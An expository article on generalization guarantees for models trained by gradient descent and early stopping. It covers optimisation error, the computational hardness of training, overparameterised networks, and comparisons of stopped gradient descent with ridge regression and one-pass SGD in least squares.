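# Generalization guarantees for models trained by gradient descent and early stopping

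## Why theory about exact minimisers does not describe trained networks

A generalization guarantee is a mathematical bound on the error that a machine-learning model makes on data outside its training set. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers, to fit a set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, such as the size and location of a house with its sale price. Users care about how well the model predicts new examples. A model with enough weights can overfit, meaning that it reproduces every price in its training set, including those distorted by a hasty sale or a typing mistake, but misjudges the next house.

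A generalization guarantee rests on assumptions about the data and on a description of the trained model. Statisticians who work on neural networks have often simplified that description by studying the network that fits the training data best among all networks of a given design. Practitioners instead start from random weights, improve them in many small steps, and stop at some point, often well before the fit is as close as it could get. This procedure does not compute the best-fitting network, so a theorem about that network applies to the trained one only with further argument, which is the hard part.

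### Risk, minimisers and gradient descent

Write $f$ for a predictor, a function from inputs $X$ to predicted labels, and $\ell(f(X),Y)$ for the loss, a number that measures how far the prediction lies from the label $Y$. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the data distribution, and the empirical risk (also called training error or training loss) is the average loss on the $n$ training examples:

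$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],\qquad \hat L_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(X_i),Y_i).$$

We care about the population risk $L(f)$, but we can compute only the empirical risk $\hat L_n(f)$ because the distribution is unknown. A predictor's generalization gap is the difference $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)$. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a predictor with the smallest empirical risk in a given class, and an ε-ERM has empirical risk within ε of that minimum.

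Even a perfect predictor has positive risk if the labels contain noise, so theorems usually bound the excess risk, which is the population risk minus its smallest attainable value. With squared loss, $(f(X)-Y)^2$, the best predictor is the regression function $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the average label at $x$. The excess risk of $f$ is the mean squared distance between $f(X)$ and $m(X)$. A minimax rate is the fastest rate, as $n$ grows, at which any method can reduce its worst-case excess risk over a class of problems, so a faster guarantee requires extra assumptions.

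A neural network computes its prediction by alternating weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The most common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0,x)$. A neuron is a unit that computes one weighted sum, and the neurons between input and output make up the hidden layers.

Gradient descent (GD) changes the weights $w$ by repeated small steps against the gradient of the empirical risk:

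$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla_w \hat L_n(f_{w_t}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every step uses all $n$ examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient with that of one randomly chosen example or a small batch, which makes each step far cheaper and noisier. Early stopping means returning the weights from some step before the training loss has converged. In practice people hold back part of the data as a validation set, measure the error on it every so often, and keep the weights from just before that error began to rise. The trained estimator is whatever predictor a stated algorithm returns after a stated number of steps from a stated start.

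### Three sources of error

Let $f^*$ be the best predictor of all, $f_{\mathcal F}$ the best in the chosen class of networks, $\hat f$ the ERM in that class, and $f_A$ the trained estimator. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess risk into three differences (they take expectations over the training sample throughout):

$$L(f_A)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(f_{\mathcal F})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_A)-L(\hat f)}_{\text{inexact minimisation}}.$$

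Approximation error arises when the model class is too small to contain the true function. Estimation error arises from minimising over a sample instead of the whole distribution. Optimisation error arises when training stops before reaching the minimum or never finds it.

That last difference involves population risks, which are awkward to control. Most analyses therefore work with the optimisation error, the distance on the training data between the trained estimator and the minimum: $\hat L_n(f_A)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\hat L_n(f)$. In a recent survey, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the resulting bound. The expected excess risk is at most

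$$\text{approximation error}+2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|L(f)-\hat L_n(f)|+\mathbb{E}[\text{optimisation error}].$$

The population risk of $f_A$ exceeds its empirical risk by at most the supremum, which is the largest gap between the two risks anywhere in the class. For any fixed $f$ in the class, the empirical risk of $f_A$ exceeds that of $f$ by at most the optimisation error, and the empirical risk of $f$ exceeds its population risk by at most the supremum. The result follows from adding these three inequalities and choosing the best $f$.

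In the identity, the last difference can be negative, because a network stopped in time can predict better than an ERM that has fitted the noise. The inequality loses this possibility. Its optimisation error is never negative, so stopping early can only make the bound worse. If the bound described training, training longer would always be better. Bottou and Bousquet did recommend stopping an optimiser long before convergence, but their reason was that, with a fixed budget of computing time, rough optimisation leaves time to process more examples.

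ERM theory bounds the approximation and estimation errors and sets the optimisation error to zero. According to Jiao and colleagues, this is true of both the classical analyses, which measure a class by its number of weights, and newer ones, which measure it by the size of the weights. The omission matters little for some models. If the empirical risk is a convex function of the weights and curves enough around its minimum, Bottou and Bousquet give the number of GD steps needed for accuracy $\rho$ as proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$, so each further digit of accuracy takes a fixed number of steps. But the empirical risk of a neural network is generally not convex. GD may converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and this does not by itself bound the distance to the global minimum.

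### What the theory proves about the minimiser

The benchmark for regression is a result of Charles Stone from 1982. Call a function $p$-smooth if, with $p=q+s$ for a whole number $q$ and $0<s\le 1$, all its partial derivatives of order $q$ exist and differ between any two points $x$ and $z$ by at most a constant times $\|x-z\|^s$. For $p$-smooth regression functions of $d$ inputs, the minimax rate is

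$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}.$$

With $p=2$ and a single input, the rate is $n^{-4/5}$, and halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data. With a hundred inputs, the rate is $n^{-1/26}$, and halving the error takes $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as much. This growth in the data required is called the curse of dimensionality. Because the rate is optimal, no method can improve on it without a stronger assumption about the regression function.

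Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, supplied one that suits networks. He assumed that the regression function is a composition $g_q\circ\dots\circ g_0$ in which every component of $g_i$ has smoothness $\beta_i$ and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. The ERM over a suitable class of ReLU networks then has excess risk of order

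$$\phi_n=\max_i\, n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},\qquad \beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{\ell>i}\min(\beta_\ell,1),$$

up to logarithmic factors. The adjusted smoothness $\beta_i^*$ allows for later functions in the chain that are rough enough to spoil the smoothness of earlier ones. The number of inputs $d$ has gone from the exponent. For an additive function $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$ with pieces of smoothness $\beta$, the rate is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, the same as for a single input, whether $d$ is three or a hundred (the constants may still depend on $d$).

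Schmidt-Hieber also proved that, under a mild restriction on the dimensions $t_i$, no method achieves a faster rate than $\phi_n$. Wavelet series, a standard statistical tool, provably converge more slowly than this, even for functions as simple as $h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$.

The result uses an unusual class of networks, though, in which depth grows like $\log n$, all weights lie between −1 and 1, and only about $n\phi_n\log n$ of them may be nonzero. The network may have more potential weights than data points, but most must be zero, so the minimisation must also search over which weights are nonzero. Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2020), in *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks*, called estimators with such combinatorial constraints infeasible in practice. They replaced the constraint with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and obtained an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to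 logarithms, that grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer dropped the sparsity constraint in 2021 and kept the composition rate. Both results still concern exact minimisers.

### The term that connects the theorem to training

Schmidt-Hieber was open about the difficulty and gave it a symbol. For any estimator $\hat f_n$ with values in his class of sparse networks, he defined

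$$\Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat L_n(\hat f_n)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\hat L_n(f)\Big],$$

the expected optimisation error. His main theorem has two cases. If $\Delta_n$ is at most a constant times $\phi_n L\log^2 n$, where $L$ is now the network's depth, the estimator achieves the rate $\phi_n L\log^2 n$. If $\Delta_n$ is larger, the excess risk lies between $\Delta_n/C'$ and $C'\Delta_n$ for a constant $C'$. In the second case the optimisation gap is the error, up to a constant, and the fine rate for compositions no longer matters.

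The rate therefore transfers to a trained network only if training nearly attains the global minimum, which the theorem does not guarantee. For the ERM, $\Delta_n$ is zero by definition. For SGD, Schmidt-Hieber left the size of $\Delta_n$ as an open problem and sketched one possible approach. A heuristic from the physics of disordered magnets suggests that the local minima of large networks have training losses in a narrow band above the global minimum. If this were proved, the width of the band would bound $\Delta_n$ for every method that reaches a local minimum.

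Even if $\Delta_n$ were small, the theorem would not cover plain gradient descent from a random start. It applies only to estimators that return a sparse network, and plain gradient descent leaves hardly any weight at exactly zero. The theorem also leaves early stopping no useful role, because the sparsity constraint already prevents overfitting, and within this class a large excess of training error always reappears as population risk. Ordinary training has no such constraint, so something else must prevent overfitting.

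Convergence rates have also been proved for networks trained by gradient descent, but they are weaker than those for exact minimisers. In *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, Kohler (2025) proved a rate with an exponent arbitrarily close to Stone's for one special architecture. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) acknowledge in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* that it is unknown whether gradient descent can also reach the composition rate without letting the network size or the number of steps grow exponentially with $n$.

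### Finding the minimiser is computationally hard

Finding the ERM would make $\Delta_n$ vanish, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that a fast algorithm can do this in general. The formal problem is to decide, given a network architecture, a finite data set, a loss function and a threshold, whether there are weights for which the total loss is at most the threshold. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

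The networks in these proofs can be very small. Blum and Rivest showed that training is NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP) for a network with one hidden layer of two step-activation neurons and a single output. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) traces the later work back to this result. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) recounts that Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman proved NP-hardness in 2021 for ReLU networks with no hidden neurons. Their proof lets the number of inputs grow with the problem, but Froese and Hertrich proved NP-hardness for networks with only two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and one output.

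With more outputs the problem appears to be harder still. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to the existential theory of the reals, which is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in ∃ℝ and as hard as any other problem in the class. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training in general is ∃ℝ-complete, but their proof used architectures designed to be hard to train. They conjectured that training is just as hard with ordinary architectures. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, confirmed this for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one fully connected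 hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the data have only 13 different labels, the number of data points is proportional to the number of hidden neurons, and the threshold is zero, which requires a perfect fit.

Bertschinger and colleagues' proof encodes equations as training data. A ReLU network with one hidden layer computes a function made of flat pieces, and each hidden neuron adds at most one crease. They place data points so that the available creases can fit them in essentially one way, except that the slope of one piece stays free. That slope represents an unknown. Each unknown has its own strip of the input space, and where several strips cross, one extra data point forces their slopes to satisfy an equation such as $x+y=z$. Multiplication needs a second output. Both outputs share the same creases, which makes it possible to enforce $xy=1$. Equations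 of these two kinds are enough to express any polynomial system. With a single output the construction fails, and the training problem is only NP-complete.

The same construction yields data sets with whole-number coordinates that only irrational weights can fit perfectly. A computer that stores each weight as a finite string of digits cannot represent the ERM for such data. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, it is not clear whether the question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly.

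These theorems are about worst cases and exact minima. Gradient descent may still get close enough on the data people actually have, and Bertschinger and colleagues stress that they know of no direct consequence for how hard it is to learn, as opposed to fit. If the standard conjectures hold, the theorems do rule out a proof that some fast algorithm finds the ERM for every data set. A theorem that requires $\Delta_n$ to be small must therefore make extra assumptions about the data, the initialization or the size of the network.

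### Large networks have too many minimisers

Most theorists got around the hardness results by assuming that the network is large. If hidden neurons outnumber data points and no input occurs with two different labels, there are always weights that fit the training data perfectly. Several groups have proved that gradient descent on sufficiently large networks drives the training loss to its global minimum. In this regime, where weights outnumber data, the hardness results do not apply and the optimisation error can go to zero.

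The bound above no longer controls the estimation error, because classes this large can fit any labels, which makes the supremum too large to be useful. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the usual trade-off between approximation and complexity suggests, but does not prove, that learning is impossible for some architectures used in practice. The definition of the ERM also no longer determines a single predictor.

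A model with two weights and one data point shows that minimising the training loss does not determine a model's predictions. Let $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let the only training example be the input $(1,1)$ with label 1. Every pair with $w_1+w_2=1$ has zero loss, but the prediction at the new input $(1,0)$ is $w_1$, which can be any number. Each step of gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, so it converges to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ from $(0,0)$ and to $(2,-1)$ from $(3,0)$. Both results are empirical risk minimisers, but they predict $\tfrac12$ and $2$ at the new input because gradient descent started from different points.

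Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) proved in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* that a network trained to nearly the minimum loss can predict poorly. They ran gradient descent on all the weights of a sum of many small networks with a sigmoid activation. Under mild conditions on the sample, and with probability at least $1-1/n$ over the random start, the training loss ends within $1/(n\log n)$ of the lowest value that any function could reach. Yet the estimator's worst-case expected excess risk stays above 1/6 for all large $n$, however smooth the regression function, while other methods attain Stone's rate on the same class of problems. The theorem requires sizes far beyond any practical use. With one input, two hidden layers and the narrowest subnetworks allowed, it needs $n^{37}$ subnetworks and $2n^{97}$ steps.

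Kohler and Krzyżak's counterexample puts the inputs on a finite set of points and uses labels of +1 and −1 that average zero at every point, so the right prediction is always 0. If the inputs are spread evenly over $n$ points and we draw $n$ examples, on average about 37% of the points appear exactly once. A perfect fit predicts +1 or −1 at each of these points, which gives a squared error of 1 relative to the right prediction, so the average excess risk is at least about 0.37, however large $n$ is. Their network's output weights start at zero, so it correctly predicts 0 everywhere before the first step, and all of its excess risk comes from training.

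The counterexample depends on inputs that repeat, in which case every near-perfect fit fails. Kohler and Krzyżak point out that Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov had found a method that fits every noisy label exactly and still attains the optimal rate, provided the inputs have a probability density bounded above and away from zero. On the same data, a function that passes through all the labels but rises to a thousand between them would also have zero training loss. A user cannot tell from the training loss which of these situations applies. Even in some convex problems, which have none of the difficulties of networks, every near-minimiser fails while an algorithm that stops elsewhere succeeds.

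No general method finds the ERM for small networks, and for large ones more than one predictor can be an ERM. A guarantee for a trained network therefore has to be about the training. It should specify the algorithm, its starting point, when it stops, and whether that stopping time can be computed from the data. It should also specify the assumptions on the distribution and how fast the excess risk falls under them as $n$ grows. Least squares is the place to begin, because the whole path of gradient descent can be written down in that case.

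## Least squares: stopped gradient descent against ridge regression and one-pass SGD

Least squares fits a linear predictor $f(x)=w\cdot x$ by minimising the squared error on the training examples. Suppose the labels follow $Y_i=w^*\cdot X_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $w^*$ is an unknown vector of true weights and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. This problem is well-specified, meaning that the best predictor is linear. The approximation error is therefore zero, and all of the excess risk comes from fitting a finite, noisy sample. The size of the excess risk depends on when training stops.

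### How gradient descent fits each direction

Put the inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, and take half the average squared error, $\frac{1}{2n}\|y-Xw\|^2$, as the training loss (the half only removes a factor of 2 from the gradient). Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, then follows the equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac1n X^\top(y-Xw),\qquad w(0)=0.$$

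The eigenvectors of the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma=X^\top X/n$ are perpendicular directions in the input space. The eigenvalue $s$ of a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it, so the inputs vary a lot in a strong direction (large $s$) and little in a weak one. In these coordinates the equation separates. If $\hat w_i$ is the exact least-squares weight in direction $i$, then

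$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=s_i(\hat w_i-w_i),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i(t)=(1-e^{-s_it})\,\hat w_i.$$

Gradient flow run for time $t$ fits a fraction $1-e^{-st}$ of the least-squares weight in a direction with eigenvalue $s$, so it fits directions with larger eigenvalues faster. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ fits a fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^k$ after $k$ steps, which is close to the flow's fraction at time $t=k\eta$. With $\eta=0.5$, $k=20$ and $s=0.1$, gradient descent fits 0.64 of the weight and the flow fits 0.63.

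*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) covers every schedule of step sizes by replacing the power $(1-\eta s)^k$ with the product $\prod_{j=1}^k(1-\eta_js)$. If $\eta_j$ shrinks like $1/j^2$, this product does not tend to zero, so gradient descent does not converge to the minimiser however long it runs.

Ridge regression minimises $\frac1n\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$. In the same coordinates, it fits the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of each least-squares weight. Both methods are spectral filters, meaning that they multiply each least-squares weight by a number that depends only on the eigenvalue. Gradient flow fits nothing at $t=0$ and everything at $t=\infty$, as ridge does at $\lambda=\infty$ and $\lambda=0$. In between, no choice of $\lambda$ makes the filters equal at every eigenvalue, but $\lambda=1/t$ makes them similar. With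 that choice, gradient flow fits 63% at $s=1/t$ and ridge fits 50%.

The risk also separates by direction. The least-squares weight $\hat w_i$ equals the true weight $\theta_i$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2/(ns_i)$, so weak directions have the noisiest weights. An error in the weight matters in proportion to the size of the inputs along that direction. If new inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs, direction $i$ contributes $s_i$ times the squared error of its weight to the excess risk, which on average over the noise is

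$$R_i(t)=\underbrace{s_i\theta_i^2e^{-2s_it}}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1-e^{-s_it}\big)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias is the part of the signal that training has not yet fitted, and the variance is the noise it has fitted. The formula is exact for fixed design, where predictions are evaluated at the training inputs with fresh noise. It is a good approximation for new inputs when there are far more examples than weights.

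### A worked example

Take three directions with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a true weight of 1 in each, and $\sigma^2/n=0.05$. At time $t=10$ the formula gives these values:

| Eigenvalue $s$ | Fraction fitted | Bias | Variance | Risk at $t=10$ | Risk of exact minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 0.0000 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 0.0135 | 0.0200 | 0.0335 | 0.0500 |
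| 0.01 | 9.5% | 0.0082 | 0.0005 | 0.0086 | 0.0500 |
| Total | | 0.0217 | 0.0704 | 0.0921 | 0.1500 |

The exact minimiser has no bias, but its variance is 0.05 in every direction, however little signal the direction holds. In the strongest direction, this variance is small compared with the error of 1 from leaving the signal unfitted. Gradient descent has fitted that direction by $t=10$, so stopping then changes nothing. In the middle direction, leaving the whole signal unfitted would add an error of 0.1. Stopping leaves some of it unfitted, which adds 0.0135 of error but removes 0.03 of variance. In the weakest direction, leaving the signal unfitted adds an error of only 0.01, a fifth of the variance from fitting it fully. Stopped gradient descent leaves nearly all of this signal unfitted.

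The stopped predictor has an expected optimisation error of 0.069, yet stopping has lowered the population risk by 0.058.

Stopping at some finite time reduces the risk whenever there is noise. Let $a=e^{-st}$ be the unfitted fraction, so that the risk in one direction is $s\theta^2a^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1-a)^2$. For small $a$, the bias grows like $a^2` but the variance falls in proportion to $a$, so a small enough amount of shrinkage always reduces the risk. Sonthalia and colleagues give sufficient conditions for early stopping to help with new inputs and general step-size schedules, and conditions under which it does not help. They also derive an estimate of the best stopping time and check it on synthetic and real data.

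The best unfitted fraction is $a=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{s\theta^2+\sigma^2/n}$. In the example, gradient flow reaches it at $t=3.0$ in the strongest direction, $t=11.0$ in the middle one and $t=18.2$ in the weakest. All three directions must share one stopping time, and the best is about 11.2, with a total risk of 0.0919.

### How close stopped gradient descent comes to ridge

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that gradient flow at time $t$ has at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge regression with $\lambda=1/t$, at every $t$. The proof takes a few lines. Write $x=ts$. Ridge with this penalty leaves the fraction $1/(1+x)$ unfitted and fits $x/(1+x)$, and for all $x\ge0$

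$$e^{-x}\le\frac{1}{1+x},\qquad 1-e^{-x}\le1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

The first inequality implies that the bias of gradient flow is never larger than that of ridge. The second implies that its variance is at most $1.2985^2\approx1.6862$ times that of ridge. Summing over the directions gives the theorem.

The theorem makes no assumption about the inputs and applies to every true weight vector, as long as the risk is the squared error of the weights or the error at the training inputs. For the error at new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the bound only on average over true weight vectors, with all directions weighted equally. If the population covariance differs from the sample covariance, this risk includes products of the errors in different directions. These products can have either sign, so the risks can't be compared one direction at a time. Averaging removes the products, but whether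 the bound holds for each fixed vector was left open.

The choice $\lambda=1/t$ has a simple explanation. Ali and colleagues showed that gradient flow at time $t$ exactly minimises a penalised objective:

$$\frac1n\|y-Xw\|^2+\sum_i\frac{s_i}{e^{ts_i}-1}\,w_i^2.$$

For very weak directions, the penalty coefficient is close to $1/t$, as in ridge. For strong directions, it shrinks exponentially. In the example at $t=10$, it is 0.095 for $s=0.01$, 0.058 for $s=0.1$ and 0.00005 for $s=1$. Sonthalia and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for gradient descent with general step sizes. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) recovered such a quadratic penalty numerically from the weights of stopped models. At the minimum of a loss plus a penalty, the two gradients cancel, so the gradient of the loss at the stopping point can be used to estimate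 the penalty. For smooth convex losses in general, the paths of gradient descent and ridge-type penalties resemble each other less closely.

### When tuned ridge is better

In the worked example, ridge regression with $\lambda=0.05$ leaves the fraction $0.05/(s+0.05)$ unfitted. This fraction is the best possible in all three directions, and the total risk is 0.0893, slightly below the 0.0919 of optimally stopped gradient flow. Sonthalia and colleagues proved that stopped gradient descent could match any ridge solution if each eigenvector had its own learning rate, which amounts to giving each direction its own stopping time.

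Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, proved that this gap exists in all but degenerate cases when the signal favours no direction. They assume that the $p$ true weights are random and uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance $\tau^2/p$. The best ridge penalty is then $\lambda^*=\sigma^2p/(\tau^2n)$. For every sample size, step size and number of steps, plain gradient descent has strictly higher expected risk on new inputs than ridge with $\lambda^*$. One degenerate exception is a sample covariance whose positive eigenvalues are all equal, because a single stopping time can then match ridge's shrinkage in every direction.

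Stark and Steinberger recommend running gradient descent on the ridge objective instead. With a penalty of at least $\lambda^*$ and a small enough step size, the risk falls with every step towards that of the ridge solution, and with $\lambda=\lambda^*$ it approaches the benchmark. Variance still rises during training, but bias falls faster, so stopping early only saves computing time. Since $\lambda^*$ depends on the unknown $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, they estimate both from the data, which takes about as much computation as one ridge solution. They prove that the resulting risk approaches the risk with the true $\lambda^*$ as the numbers of examples and weights grow in proportion.

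Stark and Steinberger's theorem is consistent with the result of Ali and colleagues, who proved that, for the same random signals, the risk of optimally stopped gradient flow is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of optimally tuned ridge. The theorem excludes a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio is 1.03 in the worked example and was 1.0036 in a numerical comparison by Ali and colleagues with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, differences from the optimum that few practitioners would notice.

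Whether ridge or stopped gradient descent has the lower risk depends on the assumption about the signal. With Gaussian noise and Gaussian true weights that favour no direction, ridge with $\lambda^*$ is the Bayes estimator, so no method has a lower risk on average. Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if, for example, the true weight vector is parallel to the strongest eigenvector. If only the strongest direction carries signal in the worked example, and the other two true weights are zero, gradient descent has a risk of 0.051 at its best stopping time of about 2.8, while ridge has a risk of 0.062 at its best penalty of about 0.12.

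The difference can be much greater when a problem has many weak directions. To leave 0.1% of the weight unfitted in a direction with $s=1$, gradient flow needs $t=6.9$, and by then it has fitted 7% of the noise in a direction with $s=0.01$. Ridge needs $\lambda=0.001$ and fits 91% of that noise, because its unfitted part shrinks only in proportion to $\lambda$, whereas that of gradient flow shrinks exponentially in $t$.

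### A comparison for every problem

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, settled, up to a constant factor, the question that Ali and colleagues had left open. For each problem in a large class, and for every sample size and ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent on new inputs is at most a constant times that of ridge. This holds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in $n$. On some problems, however, the risk of even optimally tuned ridge exceeds that of gradient descent by a factor that grows like a power of $n$. The signal in these problems lies mostly in strong directions, where the convergence rate of ridge saturates.

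The theorem makes several assumptions about the inputs:

- Expressed along the eigenvectors of the population covariance and rescaled to unit variance, the coordinates of an input are independent of one another.
- Each coordinate is subgaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution.
- The eigenvalues have a finite sum, though there may be infinitely many of them.

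Gaussian inputs satisfy the independence assumption, which Wu and colleagues call somewhat restrictive because coordinates can be uncorrelated without being independent. The theorem also requires a well-specified problem in which the signal contributes at most $b$ times as much variance to the labels as the noise does. A further technical condition is that the true weights are random, with uncorrelated components along different eigenvectors. Unlike Ali and colleagues, Wu and colleagues allow these components to differ in size. The constant depends on $b$ and the tails of the inputs, and may exceed 1.69.

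The proof begins with an upper bound for gradient descent. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the population covariance and $w^*_i$ the true weights along its eigenvectors. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the excess risk is at most a constant times

$$\tilde\lambda^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{(w_i^*)^2}{\mu_i}+\sum_{i>k}\mu_i(w_i^*)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(k+\frac{1}{\tilde\lambda^2}\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2\Big),\qquad \tilde\lambda=\frac1{\eta t}+\frac1n\sum_{i>k}\mu_i.$$

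Here $k$ is the number of directions whose eigenvalues are large compared with $\tilde\lambda$. The first term is the part of the signal still unfitted in those directions, and the second is the whole signal in the remaining directions, the tail. The bracket in the third term is an effective dimension, which counts each of the $k$ directions once and tail directions fractionally.

Ridge regression satisfies the same bound with $\lambda$ in place of $1/(\eta t)$. The ridge solution involves the inverse of $XX^\top+n\lambda I$. The gradient descent solution has the same form, but with a matrix that lies between $\frac{1}{2}\left(XX^\top+\frac{n}{\eta t}I\right)$ and $XX^\top+\frac{2n}{\eta t}I$. Wu and colleagues could therefore replace the ridge matrix with this one throughout an earlier proof of an upper bound for ridge.

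Alexander Tsigler and Peter Bartlett had also proved a lower bound for ridge that matches the upper bound. This completes the comparison with gradient descent when the effective dimension is small relative to $n$, which two upper bounds alone could not do. When the effective dimension is not small, the risk of ridge is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$. Gradient descent can match this by stopping at step zero, because predicting 0 everywhere has risk at most $b\sigma^2$.

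### Training to convergence with more weights than examples

The effective penalty $\tilde\lambda$ does not vanish as $t$ goes to infinity, because its second part, the sum of the tail eigenvalues divided by $n$, remains. This allows a model to fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well.

When weights outnumber examples, gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, the smallest-norm weight vector that fits every training label exactly. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, which contains only one interpolator. In the earlier model with two weights and one example, this interpolator is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

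Suppose the inputs have a few strong directions and an enormous number of weak ones. The weak parts of any two training inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so the interpolator can fit the noise in each label through a component that the other examples hardly share. A new input barely overlaps with any of these components, so the fitted noise hardly affects its prediction. For the strong directions, the weak ones act like a ridge penalty.

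Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler named this benign overfitting and worked out when it occurs. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, state the criterion as follows. Let $k_0$ be the smallest $k$ for which $\mu_{k+1}$ is at most a constant times $\frac1n\sum_{i>k}\mu_i$. The minimum-norm interpolator is benign if and only if, as $n$ grows,

$$\frac{k_0}{n}\to0,\qquad \frac1n\,\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k_0}\mu_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k_0}\mu_i^2}\to\infty,\qquad \frac1n\,\frac{\sum_i\mu_i}{\mu_1}\to0.$$

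The first condition requires the number of strong directions to be small relative to the sample size. The second requires the tail to consist of far more than $n$ directions of comparable size. The third requires that the total variance not be too large compared with the variance along the strongest direction.

Many ordinary spectra fail the test. If $\mu_k=k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, then $k_0$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the interpolator's excess risk does not go to zero. Early stopping avoids this problem, and Xu and colleagues formalize its benefit as data-algorithm compatibility. A distribution is compatible with an algorithm if there are nonempty sets $T_n$ of step counts, one for each $n$, such that the largest excess risk over $t\in T_n$ goes to zero in probability. They use a set of steps because a validation set is too noisy to identify the single best one exactly.

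They proved compatibility for gradient descent under conditions on the inputs similar to those of Wu and colleagues, with subgaussian noise and true weights of bounded norm. If the covariance is fixed, there are infinitely many directions and $k_0$ is at most of order $n$, then gradient descent with a small constant step size is consistent whenever the number of steps goes to infinity more slowly than $n$. The power-law spectra meet these conditions, so stopping after $\sqrt n$ steps is consistent for all of them. This requires no knowledge of $\alpha$ or the noise level, but it may not achieve the best rate.

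In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 features, Xu and colleagues compared the minimum-norm interpolator with the best step along the path. The best step is an oracle stopping time, because finding it requires the true risk. These are some of their average excess risks over 1,000 runs:

| Spectrum $\mu_i$ | Best stopped step | Minimum-norm interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| $1/i$ | 2.40 | 24.1 |
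| $1/i^2$ | 0.214 | 43.5 |
| $1/i^3$ | 0.077 | 10.4 |
| $1/(i\log^2(i+1))$ | 0.298 | 82.4 |

The last spectrum satisfies the conditions for benign overfitting if it extends to infinitely many features. When it is cut off at 1,000 features and there are only 100 examples, it gives the worst interpolator of the four. Benign overfitting describes behavior in the limit and can be a poor guide to samples of this size.

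### Gradient descent against one pass of SGD

One-pass SGD uses each example once, so it takes only $n$ steps. In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, the step size starts at $\eta$, which must be at most $1/(4\sum_i\mu_i)$, and halves after every $n/\log n$ examples. Depending on the problem, either this algorithm or gradient descent can be worse than the other by an arbitrarily large factor.

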